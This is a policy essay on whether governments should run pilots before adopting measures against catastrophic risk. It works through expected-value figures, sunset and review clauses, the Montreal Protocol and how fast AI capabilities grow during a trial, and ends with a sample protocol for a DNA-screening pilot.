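Real pilots also make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the measure works, the expected gain from following it is

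17 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 40) ≈ 762

Piloting the measure first is worse than adopting it at once, and barely better than waiting and then ignoring the result. Governments should adopt the measure as long as the chance that it works is above 40/(100 + 40), or about 29 per cent, and before the pilot that chance is already 60 per cent. A negative result lowers it to 27 per cent, only just enough to change the decision. Counting catastrophes in five pilot countries for five years would be even less useful, because a period without one barely changes anyone's confidence in a measure.

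### What could change the answer

The table omits what the pilot countries gain or lose during the trial. If they make up a share f of the world, the total for a perfect pilot is 1,020 + 132f. Five average countries out of 190 would add less than 4, so the omission hardly matters. If f is 1, every country is in the pilot and the total is 1,152, the same as for adopting now and repealing on failure.

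It matters much more whether the first three years show if the measure works. When every country adopts it at once, evaluators have no comparison group, and governments may not notice that it has failed. They may also keep a failed measure because a ministry has come to depend on it. If they repeal a failed measure with probability q, adopting now is worth 880 + 272q. They would have to repeal just over half of all failures for this to beat a perfect pilot.

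Repeal can also be expensive, for example if firms that bought equipment must be compensated. If it costs 330, adopting now and repealing on failure is no better than waiting for a perfect pilot. Health economists have studied the same problem for new treatments. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) compares adopting a treatment without further evidence, adopting it while running a trial, and delaying it for a trial. It shows that the costs of reversing a decision lower the value of information that arrives after adoption. According to *The option value of delay in health technology assessment*, if a decision is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one when the information is worth more than its expected cost. In *Assessing the expected value of research*, Grimm describes both courses that include research as options for NICE, the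 body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments. Adopting during a trial is called "Recommendation with Research", and delaying for a trial is called "Only in Research".

Whether governments should wait for a pilot also depends on how large a loss a failed measure would cause. If the loss were 20 a year instead of 40, adopting now would be worth 1,040 even if governments could never repeal the measure, and a perfect pilot would not be worth the wait. If the loss were 200 a year, adopting now and repealing on failure would be worth only 960, so governments should wait.

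How soon the danger comes also matters. If half of the benefit from a working measure came in the first three years, because the danger was greatest then, a perfect pilot would be worth 600, while adopting at once would be worth 880. Even with steady benefits, a perfect pilot that takes longer than five years and four months is worse than adopting at once. More time than that passed between the European regulator's opinion on the malaria vaccine and WHO's recommendation.

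A few years of piloting may well be enough to learn whether officials can carry out a measure, whether people follow it and whether it has a measurable effect. If governments already believe all three and doubt only that the measure would lower global risk, they will learn little from a pilot and might as well decide now.

### Precaution and the case for waiting

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains the best-known version of the precautionary principle. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

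The argument against delay is strong when the danger is near. Suppose a measure would halve the yearly risk of a global catastrophe. If the yearly risk without the measure is 1 per cent, a three-year delay raises the chance of a catastrophe in that time from about 1.5 to 3 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the delay raises the chance from about 14 to 27 per cent. Governments could not undo the catastrophe by making a good decision later, and the pilot they were waiting for could not have measured the reduction in risk.

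But the measure might also do irreversible harm. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats as a precaution, and the drugs killed some of their patients. A strict laboratory rule could push dangerous experiments into countries without inspectors. An ineffective treaty may take up ten years of diplomacy that could have produced a better one, while governments assume they have dealt with the problem. Once a law has created jobs and habits, its supporters may keep it in force long after evidence has accumulated against it.

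Supporters of acting now and supporters of waiting can both appeal to irreversible harm, so governments have to compare the harms case by case. The argument for acting now is stronger for a duty to report AI incidents, because it costs firms little and a parliament can quickly repeal it. Solar geoengineering might disrupt the monsoon and be dangerous to stop, so there the argument for waiting is stronger.

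### Staged adoption, expiry dates and provisional treaties

Staged adoption means introducing a measure in one group of countries after another at planned times, so that later groups serve as a comparison for earlier ones. If half the world starts now and the other half waits three years for the results, the formula above gives 1,020 + 132 × 0.5 = 1,086. This is less than the 1,152 for adopting everywhere and repealing on failure, but staging gives evaluators a comparison group. Without one, governments would have to repeal at least 76 per cent of failures for adoption everywhere to do better.

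Staged adoption also lets evaluators see what happens when half of all countries have the measure, which a five-country pilot cannot show. Leakage, for example, should be easier to see. Comparing early and late adopters is most reliable if the organisers choose the order by lot. But treaties more often give poorer countries extra time, so the late group differs from the early one in many other ways. The figure of 1,086 assumes that half the countries bring half the benefit, which is false for a weakest-link problem such as eradicating a disease.

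Another option is to adopt a measure everywhere with a date for reconsidering it. Under a sunset clause, the measure ends on that date unless governments renew it. Under a review clause, they have to examine it, but it continues unless they act. Suppose that after three years governments do what the evidence calls for 60 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing:

sunset clause: 3 × 44 + 0.6 × 17 × 60 = 744

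review clause: 20 × 44 + 0.6 × 17 × 16 ≈ 1,043

When governments fail to act, the sunset clause ends many good measures, while the review clause keeps some bad ones. The review clause does better here because the measure is worth having on average. A sunset clause is safer for a measure that governments expect to do more harm than good.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

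States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. This avoids waiting for parliaments to ratify it, which may take years, and shows how the treaty works between governments that have not all volunteered for a trial. Provisional application can last for decades, as it did for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But a government can usually leave such an arrangement quickly, as Iran did when it stopped applying the IAEA's inspection protocol.

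### Adopting first and adjusting later

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best example of adopting a measure without a national pilot and correcting it afterwards. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first version gave rich countries until the end of the 1990s to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had ten more years, which was a form of staged adoption.

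Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The treaty, which Saint Lucia has copied into its own law, lets the parties make adjustments based on these assessments (Attorney General's Chambers, *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia*, 2023). If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, and it binds every party without a new round of ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

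The parties have used both procedures repeatedly. *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia article, lists revisions in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007, 2016 and 2018. According to a United Nations handbook, the parties tightened the existing limits and adopted an amendment at each of the first two meetings to revise the treaty, in London and Copenhagen. In London they set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC use in rich countries, and in Copenhagen they moved it up to 1996.

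Some of the changes were very small. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered one figure in the formula for capping hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the less harmful substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records that the parties were still adjusting the limits on these chemicals in Quito in November 2018.

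The ozone treaty has had very good results. Braun (2023), in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, reports that governments have banned nearly 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), from the American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, credits action under the treaty with lowering the levels of these substances in the air and helping the ozone layer recover. In the Antarctic stratosphere, their levels have fallen by about a third since 2000 relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

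A single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 ozone hole was small, while the 2026 one was the largest in a decade, partly because of an unusually strong polar vortex. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. NOAA says the next full assessment is due on 31 December 2026.

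Adjustment has not corrected every flaw in the treaty. The original design exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Almost four decades after the treaty was signed, the exemption remains, and *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that such emissions are slowing the recovery.

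Skipping a pilot was less risky for the Montreal Protocol than it would be for most measures against catastrophic risk. Chemists understood how CFCs destroy ozone, and the limited number of companies that produced the chemicals found substitutes. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air worldwide and chlorine in the stratosphere, so they could tell whether the treaty was working without a comparison group. Governments that regulate laboratories or AI developers have no comparable measurements.

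### Can an AI pilot finish in time?

AI systems may change so much during a pilot that the results no longer apply. METR measures progress by the 50 per cent time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours still implies a doubling time between about 3.5 and 5.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a slower doubling, about every seven months since 2019, though it noted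 a possible acceleration after 2024.

The next table shows how much the time horizon would grow during trials of various lengths at these two rates:

| Trial | Length | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot of the Hiroshima questionnaire | 7 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| From that pilot to version 2.0 | 22 months | 9 times | 26 times |
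| A two-year national pilot | 24 months | 11 times | 35 times |
| A trial as long as the malaria vaccine's, from first injection to recommendation | 30 months | 20 times | 86 times |

A system with 35 times the time horizon is not 35 times as dangerous, or even as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

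The same company's figures show faster progress at lower rates of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October agents went from completing 23 per cent to 46 per cent of real research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. After seven months, they were therefore doing better on the longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long.

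AI progress may also speed up during a pilot. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that rate, a two-year pilot would span nearly four years of progress at the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so governments cannot fully check the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so a test chosen at the start of a pilot may be too easy to be informative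 by the end.

Some findings will last longer than others. If evaluators learn that hospitals report faults only when the form is short, that will probably still be true in two years. If they learn that an institute can find dangerous flaws in current models, it may not be able to find them in models released six months later. Findings of the first kind can justify a pilot of a year or two. For the second kind, governments would do better to adopt a testing requirement and revise the tests every few months, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol revise its limits.

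How long governments should be willing to wait for a pilot depends on whose forecast they believe. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such short timelines an outlier, and reports that even the people most worried about these risks generally think such a disaster is a few years away. Almost any pilot would finish too late to matter if a disaster came within six months. If it were a few years away, a one-year pilot would still leave time to act, but a two-year pilot followed by two years of negotiation might not.

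### A pilot protocol on one page

Organisers can set out a pilot on one page and publish it before the pilot starts. In the invented example below, ten countries volunteer to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

| To fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Companies follow the duty, and it raises the share of dangerous orders they refuse. The pilot will not show whether a pandemic becomes less likely. |
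| Comparison | The organisers form five pairs of similar countries and toss a coin in each pair. The winner starts now and the other waits. |
| Main measure | Researchers, with police permission, place 50 disguised orders for harmless test sequences in each country before the duty starts and 50 more a year later. They also count legitimate orders that companies wrongly refuse. |
| Measures abroad | Researchers count how many orders customers in the pilot countries move to foreign sellers, and place test orders with those sellers. |
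| Money | Organisers publish all spending beyond a normal budget. Each pilot country names the ministry that will pay for enforcement afterwards. |
| Decision rule | Recommend the duty to all countries if the share of test orders refused rises by at least 20 percentage points more than in the comparison countries. Drop it if the extra rise is below 5 points. Revise it if the rise is in between, or if more than 10 per cent of orders move abroad. |
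| End date | Data collection ends after 15 months, and the international body decides within three months of that. |
| If nobody decides | The duty continues in the pilot countries for one more year and then lapses. |
| Reason to stop early | If criminals obtain a dangerous sequence from a company that does not screen, the body decides at once on the evidence it has. |

The thresholds should be based on the costs and benefits of the duty, as the 29 per cent was in the example at the start. Publishing them in advance makes it harder for supporters to call a rise of 6 points a success, or for the industry to call a rise of 25 points a failure. If organisers have to change the plan, for instance because a war stops the tests in one country, they should publish the change and the reason before anyone analyses the results.
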